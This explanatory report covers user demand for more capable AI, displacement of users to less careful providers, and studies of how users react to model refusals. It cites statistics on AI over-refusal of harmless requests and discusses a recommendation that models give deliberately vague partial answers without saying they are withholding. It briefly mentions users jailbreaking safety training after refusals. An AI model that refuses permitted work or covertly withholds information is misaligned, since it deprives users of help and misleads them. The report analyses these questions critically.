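# Users' demand for more capable AI, the pressure it puts on providers, and the displacement of users to less careful alternatives

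## Users, providers and the alternatives

Displacement, in AI policy, is the movement of users from one AI service to another because of a restriction on the first. A restriction is any limit on what a service does or whom it serves. Some restrictions come from the provider, the company that offers an AI model through an app or a programming interface. For instance, it may train the model to refuse certain requests or close the service to people in some countries. Governments impose other restrictions. In either case, users still want the same things, and most can go elsewhere. If they move to a less careful provider, the restriction will do less good than its makers hoped and could even do harm.

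These services run mostly on large language models, programs that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The most capable models available at a given time are called frontier models. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make them and compete for many of the same customers.

### Who uses AI and who pays for it

The largest service is OpenAI's ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. OpenAI had announced its first billion active users by July (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). These are the company's own counts, and they give a rough minimum for the number of people who use AI. Adding other providers'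 counts would not give the total, because many people use several services, which economists call multihoming.

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Faisal puts the number of paying subscribers at more than 100 million across personal and business plans, or about one for every twelve weekly users.

The companies rank differently by revenue. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, took in $16.96 billion, up about 47%. Part of the gap comes from accounting. Both companies also sell through cloud partners such as Microsoft, where customers pay by usage. For each dollar these customers spend, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and OpenAI only about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO,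 Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

The two companies also depend on different customers. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated in June that businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that businesses began to supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue only in the third quarter. This matters for displacement because individual app users, developers and large firms leave a provider in different ways.

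People who use AI through an app can easily leave. A free user can open a different app, and a Claude Pro subscriber, who pays $20 a month, can cancel and lose at most the rest of the month. Little apart from habit keeps either of them from switching, and PitchBook describes customer retention in consumer AI businesses as "behavioral rather than contractual".

Developers write software that sends requests to a model through a programming interface. They pay for each token, with no minimum commitment. The interface is Anthropic's largest sales channel by revenue, according to the investor site InterCapital. To switch providers, a developer changes a few lines of code, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which offer hundreds of models through one account, make this simpler. But a new model responds differently to the same instructions, so the developer also has to rewrite some of them and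 test the product again. When the developer switches, the product's users switch too, often without knowing it.

Large firms may also sign contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate. To switch providers, they then have to wait for the contract to run out or pay twice. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the consultancy Forrester advises buyers to resist long-term deals. Other firms buy through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports from the company's prospectus that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through these marketplaces. They also carry rival models, so a firm can change its model and keep its supplier.

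Some departures also cost a provider more than others. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, by Nolan's account, so losing one of them would hurt its income far more than losing a million free users. PitchBook estimated that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were together spending at least 1.4 times as much, even after accounting for those that had left. But customers can spend more with Anthropic and with its rivals at the same time. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told the news agency AFP that "no one buys only one" provider any more. If this one executive's impression is roughly right, a good deal of displacement will happen without any customer closing an account, as firms send one kind of task to another provider and leave the rest where it was.

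### Closed and open-weight models

How far a restriction reaches depends on who holds the model. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps this file on its own or its partners' servers, so users can send requests and receive answers without getting the file. The developer can therefore have the model refuse requests, watch for misuse, suspend accounts or withdraw the model from everyone, and each of these takes effect at once.

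The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. After that, as eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* explains, neither the company nor a government can take it back. The copies sit on machines that the developer does not control and mostly could not find. They also work without any contact with the developer, which pleases firms that want to keep their data private but means that the developer sees no misuse either. It may delete the original or publish a safer version, and nobody has to switch. Further training can even remove the refusals that the developer built in. (News reports often call these models "open-source". Strictly, that term would require more than the weights, such as the code used in training.)

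Users have a serious alternative in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in mid-2026. It came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on several benchmarks, and any firm with suitable hardware could run it on its own servers.

Suitable hardware is expensive, though, which leaves some room for control. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, and a host can filter requests or suspend an account much as the provider of a closed model can. But a user turned away by one host can try another or buy the hardware. Governments and developers have more control before release, when they can still decide not to publish the weights. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that China too would not want models to be open if it considered them as risky as Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model that the US government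 restricted in June 2026.

### What a user can do about a restriction

If a provider starts to demand proof of identity before its model will answer questions about software vulnerabilities, a security engineer who asks such questions every day has four options. She can accept the restriction and show her passport. She can get around it by borrowing a colleague's account or disguising the question as something harmless. She can take these questions to another provider or to an open-weight model on her own computer. Or she can stop asking, and either do the work without AI or leave it undone.

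Circumvention, or getting round a restriction, differs from displacement in that the user stays on the restricted service, where the provider has a chance of catching them. In both cases the restriction fails to prevent the use. Circumvention seems to be common. Nolan reported that Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On its first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Some of those customers may have broken a rule that nobody was enforcing, without getting round a safeguard (a measure against harmful use or behaviour). The figure does show that a provider loses paying customers when it enforces its rules.

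Some restrictions leave users with fewer than all four options. Users can accept an identity check. If a provider withdraws a model altogether, they have nothing to circumvent and can at most accept an older or weaker model in its place. A rule that applies only to foreigners gives them a reason to pose as locals.

Two quantities describe what happens to the use that leaves a service because of a restriction. The diversion share is the fraction of that use that moves to another service instead of stopping. If a restriction drives away 1,000 requests a day, and 600 of them move to other services while the other 400 stop, the diversion share is 60%. Requests from users who accepted or circumvented the restriction are not counted, because they never left. The harm ratio is the expected harm per use at the alternative divided by the expected harm per use at the restricted service, where expected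 harm is the damage a use could do, weighted by its likelihood. A ratio of 1 means the expected harm per use is the same at both services, and a ratio of 3 means it is three times as high at the alternative. Multiplying the diversion share by the harm ratio gives the harm that reappears elsewhere as a fraction of the harm avoided at the restricted service.

Both numbers have to describe the use that the restriction drove away, because averages over all users can mislead. Most people who run into a refusal have no bad purpose, and they may give up or rephrase. Someone set on misuse has more reason to look for a model that will comply. The diversion share could therefore be low for users as a whole but high among the few who matter most for safety.

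### Two claims about demand

Arguments about AI and its users often combine two separate claims. The pressure claim is that demand makes providers build and release more capable models, and sooner than they otherwise would. The displacement claim is that restricting one provider sends its users to a less careful one. Either could be true without the other, since providers might compete to build better models even if no users ever left over a refusal, and users might leave a restricted provider even if no company was developing new models.

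Two steps need evidence to show that users' demand for more capable AI puts pressure on providers. First, customers must reward capability, which would show in their spending when a better model appears and prices stay the same. Second, providers must respond, which would show in budgets, release dates or internal documents that changed because customers were leaving or threatening to. The second step is much harder to establish, because scientific ambition, investors' expectations and rivalry between states also lead companies to build more capable models. For OpenAI's strong third quarter, even the first step is uncertain, because its models got better and cheaper at about the same time. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* tied the growth to demand for the company's newer models and its products for firms, while Dina, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting,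 adds aggressive price cuts to the causes. Revenue figures alone also cannot show whether OpenAI built those models because customers wanted them.

Testing the displacement claim would require following users from before a restriction until after it, and ideally comparing them with similar users whom it did not affect, to measure the diversion share. It would also require putting the same kinds of request to the services those users moved to, to find out whether those services are worse. Advocates of the claim often offer much less evidence. eNCA links a surge of interest in open models to the US restrictions of June 2026, and reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But the government gave its order in early June, when most of that period was over, and the same article names the rising cost of closed models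 as a reason for the shift. Companies' share of a marketplace can also fall while use of their models grows, and market share does not measure harm.

Environmental economists have studied an older form of the displacement claim for decades. When one country adopts strict pollution rules, some production may move to countries with laxer ones, an effect they call leakage. For carbon dioxide, they usually measure leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. At a leakage rate of 30%, the rule still cuts global emissions by 70% of the domestic fall, and it increases them only if the rate exceeds 100%. Displacement can happen faster in AI, because a developer can change models within days, while a steelworks takes years to move.

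## How much users want more capable models

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied which models buyers choose and what they pay for them. They collected price and usage data from OpenRouter, which handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025. A token, the unit in which providers count and price text, is roughly a short word or part of one. They also used daily usage data by firm from Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, for July 2023 to June 2025. Both sources leave out people who chat with a model in an app.

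OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026), in *AI Premium*, put its share of the world's monthly token use at about 2%, and nearly half of its recent traffic is programming. Its customers are mostly app developers who want to be able to switch, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability. Large firms with their own contracts probably react more slowly. People who use a provider's app may move to a new model at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers, but often only because the provider has made it the default, so the move is weak evidence of what they wanted.

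### Falling prices and better models

Demirer and colleagues measure capability with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. The index combines eight benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, programming problems and competition mathematics. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.24 and the best model of December 2025 scored above 0.7. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so the choice of tests probably matters little. Differences between scores are harder to interpret, because a gain of 0.01 may be worth more or less to a user at 0.20 than at 0.60.

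The price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. The lowest price per token for a model at GPT-4's level fell roughly 1,000-fold in about two years. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold fall from GPT-3 in June 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2026, though the later model is also much better. It also finds that flagship models have not followed this decline, because those that reason at length before answering cost much more.

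Yet throughout 2025, the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed near $1 per million tokens sent to a model and between about $2 and $4 per million tokens the model wrote. The models they used improved over the same period. The median model score, weighted by the number of tokens each model processed, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 at the end of the year.

Demirer and colleagues read this as demand for capability. By the end of 2025, a developer satisfied with GPT-4's level of performance could have paid almost nothing, but most developers chose a better model at about the usual price. In a version of the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) make the claim more firmly, writing that firms are "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall" (quoted in asator's German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*).

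Part of the rise may have other causes. Providers of closed models usually launch a new version at the old version's price, so a customer who stays with one family of models gets the improvement without deciding to spend more. New customers may have brought harder work. The models on offer also improved. About half of those released in the second half of 2025 scored above 0.4, so the typical token went to a model about as good as the typical new release. And the price per task can rise even when the price per token is steady, because providers also charge for the text that reasoning models produce while working out an answer.

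The launch of Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 was a fairly good test of demand for better models, because Anthropic charged nearly the same for it as for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Use of the older model on OpenRouter fell at once by about as much as use of the new one rose, although many customers stayed with 3.7. The same happened when 3.7 replaced 3.5, and use of rival models such as GPT-4o barely changed then. So customers did switch to the better model, but in the first weeks they came mostly from Anthropic's older one. Over several months they also moved between companies. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, and then Google took the lead with its new Gemini models. This is some evidence that a provider that stops improving its models will lose developers, at least those who can switch easily.

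### Most use stays below the frontier

In December 2025, nine out of ten tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less, while the best available scored above 0.7. Price is an obvious reason. Across the models on OpenRouter, a score 0.1 higher on the index went with a price almost 50% higher. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses the best models are not worth the extra cost.

The gap remained in 2026. Tunguz (2026), an investor, counted a model as near the frontier if its score was within 10% of that week's best. Among OpenRouter's top models, those near the frontier handled about 17.5% of tokens in the thirteen weeks from early November 2025, and 14.6% in the thirteen weeks to late May 2026.

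How much capability people use depends heavily on the work. In late 2025, the models that OpenRouter's customers used for programming scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Customers also used weaker models for role-play. Demirer and colleagues describe programmers as working close to the frontier, which seems overstated given an average of 0.51, but programmers adopt new models faster than most users.

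The stakes of a task are a poor guide to what people pay. Customers doing search engine optimization (helping web pages rank higher in search results) paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens sent. Those doing translation paid $0.17, and those doing legal work paid only $0.16, although a legal mistake can be very expensive.

All these figures count tokens, so a token of cheap bulk translation counts as much as a token of difficult programming. Spending is distributed differently. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers requests that software products send to models through Vercel's gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. In July 2026, Anthropic received 65% of the spending there with 30% of the tokens, at 4.4 times the average price of its competitors' tokens. A provider deciding what to build next has good reason to care more about spending than about token counts. The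 demand that pays for new models is therefore probably stronger than the token counts suggest, though some of Anthropic's premium may reflect reliability or reputation.

### What lower prices do to total demand

When a product gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it, but their total spending can rise or fall. Economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. At an elasticity of −1, the extra use offsets the lower price and total spending stays about the same. If demand responds more strongly, a price cut raises total spending. Greater efficiency can then increase the total use of a resource, an effect known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal. For AI, it would mean that models that need less computing per task lead to more computing overall.

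The elasticity is hard to estimate because better models both cost more and attract more use, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of only −0.55 in a simple comparison across OpenRouter. To hold quality fixed, they compared companies that host the same open-weight model, looked at how each host's traffic changed with its price, and found an elasticity of −1.11. At that elasticity, a host that cuts its price by 10% would process about 12% more tokens and earn about 1% more revenue.

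But much of that extra traffic would come from other hosts of the same model, partly because OpenRouter's software favors cheap hosts when the customer has not picked one. If every provider cut prices together, none would gain customers from the others, and total use would rise by less. If the elasticity for the whole market were −0.5, for example, a general price cut of 10% would raise use by about 5% and lower spending by about 5%. This is why Demirer and colleagues doubt that the Jevons paradox holds in the short run, even though their own elasticity estimate is slightly above one in size.

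It may still hold over a longer period, since firms need time to find uses for cheap models and build products around them. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, reports some evidence of this. As small, fast models became cheaper, developers built them into many more products, and total consumption rose sharply. But the models were also improving, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from lower prices.

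The elasticity also doesn't directly measure how much users want capability, because Demirer and colleagues estimated it from identical models. *State of AI* infers from the heavy use of expensive models such as Claude Sonnet that customers will pay more for a model that is clearly better or that they trust more. If total demand responds only weakly to price, providers as a group cannot earn much more by charging less, and better models are one of the few other ways to increase revenue.

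### Capability, tone and format

People may prefer a model for its reasoning or only for its style. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, separated these two reasons using votes from LMArena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, for a tie or for neither. The site picks the models at random and reveals their names only after the vote, so brand and price cannot influence the choice. The data cover about 242,000 comparisons from mid-2024 and mid-2025, and Caoui used about 85,000 of them to estimate what voters value.

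The calculation treats the value of an answer to a user as a sum:

value = (taste for style × style of the answer) + (taste for capability × capability of the model) + other quality of the model + chance

Style includes the answer's length, tone and readability, and its use of lists, tables and bold text. Capability consists of the model's benchmark scores, whether it can reason before answering, and how much text it can take in at once. Users' tastes for each vary by person and by question. For example, someone who wants a table of train times may not want a table in a poem. If users keep choosing the better-scoring model even when two answers are similar in style, the estimated taste for capability goes up.

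Caoui then compared the models available in July 2024 with those of July 2025. For a user who picks the best model for each question, their value rose from 4.60 to 6.35 on the scale of the calculation. To find out how much of this came from capability, Caoui recalculated the 2025 value as if the newer models still wrote in the average style of 2024. The result was 5.66. Capability therefore accounts for 1.06 of the total gain of 1.75, or about 61%, and style for the rest. For a user who sticks with one provider, capability's share is 58%. It also depends on the kind of question:

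| Kind of question | Share of gain from capability | Share of gain from style |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 71% | 29% |
| Mathematics | 68% | 32% |
| Writing | 65% | 35% |
| Seeking information | 60% | 40% |
| Casual conversation | 57% | 43% |
| Practical guidance | 56% | 44% |

Capability matters more than style in every case, but a provider could evidently please many users just by changing how its model writes. Some kinds of capability also don't please everyone. Voters preferred models with higher knowledge-test scores for all kinds of question, but higher coding scores were associated with less popular answers to at least half of the writing, conversation and information questions.

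The split between style and capability depends on how length is counted. Caoui counts it as style, but answers roughly doubled in length between the two periods, and longer answers may also be more complete. Counting some of the added length as capability would raise capability's share of the gain. LMArena's visitors are also more technical than most users and may notice differences that others would miss, so the total gain could be smaller for the general public. Their votes are good evidence of what they like but weak evidence of what they would do as customers, because they pay nothing and have no subscription to cancel.

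Caoui also puts the year's gain at $37 to $53 per user per month, assuming that the average American user got $98 a month of value from these models in 2024. The 2024 date is doubtful, because *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports the $98 figure from a survey in July 2025. It was the average payment that American adults wanted for giving up chatbots for a month, and by March 2026 it had risen to $124.50. The median was far lower, at $3.40 in the first survey and $11.40 in the second, because a minority valued chatbots very highly.

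### What people say about the pace of AI

In polls, most Americans say AI is developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey published in October 2026 in which 64% said so, 27% called the pace about right and 8% found it too slow. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten think the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported similar views on pace, with 63% answering "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly".

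Other polls put the figure higher or lower. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% from an Economist/YouGov survey in May, while *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports half of voters in September. The polls used different wording and samples, so the gap is not evidence that opinion changed over the year. In a survey in February and March by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

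These polls include people who never use a chatbot, so AI users and people worried about AI could be mostly different people. A March 2026 Ipsos survey, listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, suggests that the two groups overlap a good deal. In it, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% agreed with both.

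Those people's views are consistent. A programmer can like the model she has and still want its successor tested for longer. If she stopped using AI, she would fall behind colleagues who kept using it, and her choice would have almost no effect on the pace of development. A rule that slowed down every company would change the pace without putting her at a disadvantage to her colleagues.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in experiments on social media, in which college students made choices with real money at stake. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) summarizes the results for TikTok. On average, students valued four weeks of access at $55 if everyone else kept theirs. But TikTok's users would have paid an average of $24 to have everyone on campus off it, including themselves. Including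 nonusers, the average was $43.

The parallel with AI is only partial, because a chatbot works just as well for a lone user, whereas TikTok loses much of its appeal when friends leave. The pressure to use a chatbot comes more from competition at work or school. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* describes another way the same trap could arise. As people turn to AI, sites where humans answer each other's questions, such as Stack Overflow, become less useful, and in the paper's mathematical model every user can end up worse off than if the AI did not exist. The model proves that this outcome is possible but doesn't show how likely it is.

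A provider's sales figures don't show whether its subscribers would vote for slower development, because a subscription brings in the same money either way. Polls have a different weakness, since respondents give up nothing by answering. In a 2025 survey that did at least mention a tradeoff, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Agreeing to that in a survey is still much easier than staying with a careful company when a competitor has the better model.

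## Whether users punish refusals and reward safety

Most users cannot check how careful a provider is. They notice its safety policy when a model refuses one of their requests or when the company is in the news. Refusals could therefore drive some users away, while a reputation for safety could attract others. Researchers have studied refusals more closely than reputation, mostly by counting users' votes on individual answers.

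### Votes against refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and choose a winner or declare a tie. The site combines the votes into a ranking in which beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, call this ranking a widely cited reference in the industry. A model that loses votes by refusing may therefore look worse even to people who have never visited the site.

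Pasch excluded conversations with follow-up messages, leaving 49,938 comparisons of two answers to a single request. Pasch then labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a small language model to classify the rest. In an ethical refusal, the answering model declines because the request seems unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, for example when asked how to hack a computer. In a technical refusal, it lacks the information or the ability to answer, as when asked for the current price of gold. Pasch counted answers that gave both reasons as ethical refusals. A third kind of answer, the disclaimer, contains a warning but still tries to help. The classifier was right on 88% of the labelled answers held back from training.

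| Kind of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Models that refuse more often may also lose votes for other reasons, so Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the type of answer the opponent gave, and the length and relevance of both answers. After these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21.

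Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they seem to judge the user. That may be so, but the answers that refusals compete against probably differ too. When one model replies that it can't look up the price of gold, the other has often made up a number, which a visitor may see through. A model that declines to write a crude joke is usually up against one that wrote it. Votes alone can't show whether users were offended by the refusal or liked the other answer.

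Visitors penalized refusals somewhat less when the request was clearly sensitive. Pasch ran every request that had met an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged ones won 7% and lost 55%. Refusals of requests about illegal activity won 15% and lost 34%, and the rest were ties. The many ties suggest that the other model often refused as well, which would reduce the losses even if visitors approved of neither refusal. The filter had not flagged 70% of the ethically refused requests, which included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Providers could therefore avoid much of the penalty, with little loss of safety, by no longer refusing such requests.

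### Partial answers and the wording of refusals

Users' preferences also depend on how a model refuses. Among ethical refusals, an answer longer by one standard deviation (a measure of how much lengths typically vary) won about 9 percentage points more often. This may be because longer refusals tend to contain an explanation or offer an alternative, but people may also prefer longer text in general, as they do with ordinary answers.

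Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested the wording directly. They recruited 480 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had each of them rate eight answers, 3,840 in all. The requests were neutral on their face, and each came with either a harmless or a harmful motive for the participant to imagine. For instance, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or might want material to offend a particular group. The participant then saw one of five responses:

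- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that offered a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and never mentions a refusal
- a full answer

Participants rated the responses on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and their willingness to use the model again. They liked full answers best, even when they were imagining a harmful motive. Partial compliance came second, and on every positive measure its drop from a full answer was less than half that of a flat refusal. Refusals with reasons and offers of a safer topic ranked between partial compliance and flat refusals. The imagined motive made little difference overall, although participants imagining a harmful one reacted worse to refusals.

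Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to keep users satisfied without giving them dangerous information. But they define it as an answer that looks cooperative and is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", so a user may not realise that the model is withholding something. Participants rated the answers straight after reading them, before trying to use them. A chemistry teacher who later found the key step missing might have preferred the model to have openly refused. Participants were also role-playing, so the ratings from those playing users with harmful motives are weak evidence of how real criminals would react.

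Partial answers can also give away too much. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models handle questions about biological research, found that nine of 18 frontier models partly answered questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Only about a third of these partial answers came with a safety reason. Counting refusals would miss these answers, and it is unclear whether they would help anyone do harm.

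Training may discourage partial answers even if users prefer them. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models from 2024 and 2025 used partial compliance less than other forms of refusal. They then tested six automatic graders, including five reward models, which score answers during training so that a model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. The graders often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal. Pasch's *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025) found that AI models acting as judges rated ethical refusals, but not technical ones, more favourably than human users did. A provider that relies on AI judges could train its models to refuse in ways its customers dislike, and its test scores would not reveal the problem.

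Ethical explanations were still common in 2026. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of how models phrase refusals, found that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B cited ethics in 75% of its refusals, and in 83% when it reasoned before answering.

### From a lost vote to a lost customer

These studies show that people dislike refusals, but they don't estimate how many users a provider loses as a result. Preferring another answer in a test is different from leaving a provider, especially when the answer is a refusal, because a visitor to the Arena has both answers on the screen, while a customer sees only the refusal and has to decide whether another service is worth the trouble. The participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* had no service to leave.

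Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to an answer by examining what people did after a refusal in two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and at other times answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment and measured how often the user wrote again after the model's first reply. Simply comparing people who met a refusal with people who got an answer would mislead, because they had asked for different things.

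The collections produced 13 estimates precise enough to use, each for one model and one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version.

Adjusting for what people had asked greatly changed the results for some models. Users of Koala-13B, an early open-weight model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the gap shrank to about 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who made risky requests tended to stop early whatever the model replied. Riskier users who leave a provider may likewise do so for reasons other than its refusals.

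Users who kept writing after a refusal may still have been dissatisfied. In one set of risky conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. About 17% used tricks to get around the model's safety training, compared with 5% after an answer. In the terms used earlier, these users chose circumvention over displacement. Refusals also put off GPT-4o's users less in a set of conversations selected for risk, where the drop was 2.9 points, than in general traffic, where it was 7.6. So the users whose departure would matter most for safety may be among the most persistent, at least within a conversation.

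Kireyev did not measure whether people closed their accounts or took the request elsewhere, and someone who gives up on a conversation may return later. The two collections come from free research sites with many enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the figures to commercial products.

Many users already have accounts with more than one AI service, so they can switch without closing any. Awan and colleagues surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums on Reddit. Of those who gave complete answers about their habits, 82% used at least two AI services. When asked for the most frustrating limitation of these services, 15% complained of censorship, which included refusals and blocked creative writing. Only made-up facts were a more common complaint, at 22%. Users of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, gave its content policy as their most important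 reason for choosing it, though only 26 people rated Grok.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) model this kind of competition in *User preferences for large language model refusals*. They used Arena votes to estimate how users decide whether to make a risky request and which model's answer they prefer, given that some models may refuse. Closed models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but also refused more. Their refusals allowed weaker open models to compete for risky requests, since users value a mediocre answer more than none. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, open models would lose this advantage, and the market could become more concentrated among closed providers.

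This supports one part of the displacement claim, that risky requests move from strict providers to more permissive ones. It also means a closed provider may have a commercial reason to favour uniform rules, in addition to any concern for safety. The London School of Economics repository holds only the abstract, which gives no estimates, so the size of either effect is unclear. The market shares are also based on Arena votes, and outside the Arena a user has to find the open model first and perhaps pay a host to run it.

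### Trust and what users would pay for

If users valued safety highly, one might expect the providers they trusted most to attract the most users. In June 2026, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants about trust and use for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Zou, who works at the company Profound, weighted the answers to match the age and education of American AI users. A person's main assistant is the one they use for most kinds of task.

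| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Users on a paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 32% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 18% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 34% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 28% |
| Grok | 20% | 2% | 21% |

The assistants ranked in a different order on trust. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT, 66% placed Claude above Gemini, and 60% placed ChatGPT above Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users. Its share was much higher in coding, at 33%, which suggests that people choose Claude more for its technical ability than for its trustworthiness.

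People may also come to trust an assistant by using it. Of the people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that trust in Claude comes from experience. But the survey took place at a single point in time, and people who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try its model. Either way, a trusted provider gains little from people who have never tried it.

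Grok's permissive reputation has not made it many people's main assistant, though a fifth of users had opened it in the past month. Some may have had questions that other models refused, while others may have used it because it is built into the social network X.

Zou also ran an experiment on what users would pay for. Each participant saw six pairs of imaginary plans and picked one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because these features varied independently, Zou could estimate how much each one affected the chance that a participant would pick a plan. A promise that nobody would read the conversations raised that chance by 11.6 percentage points, while each extra dollar a month lowered it by about 1 point. Dividing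 the first effect by the second gives the promise a value of $11.20 a month. Users valued answers without sponsored content at $6.46 a month and a promise not to train on their conversations at $2.97.

Participants didn't spend real money, so they may have overstated what they would pay. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan because it protected their privacy better, and about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Still, they valued keeping other people from accessing their conversations at $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, as one would expect if they took the choices seriously.

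People also have more reason to buy privacy than any other kind of safety, because it protects the buyer. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a weapon protects everyone, including people who didn't pay for it, and the buyer may notice only the occasional refusal. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on that kind of safeguard. Zou's figures therefore shouldn't be taken as the value of safety in general, and people might pay much less for protection against other people's misuse.

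### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

In early 2026, many Americans switched AI provider over a question of principle. Anthropic had refused to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it lost its Pentagon contract on February 27. OpenAI announced its own agreement the next day, worth up to $200 million according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Social media users called on people to drop ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the same day, as Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports.

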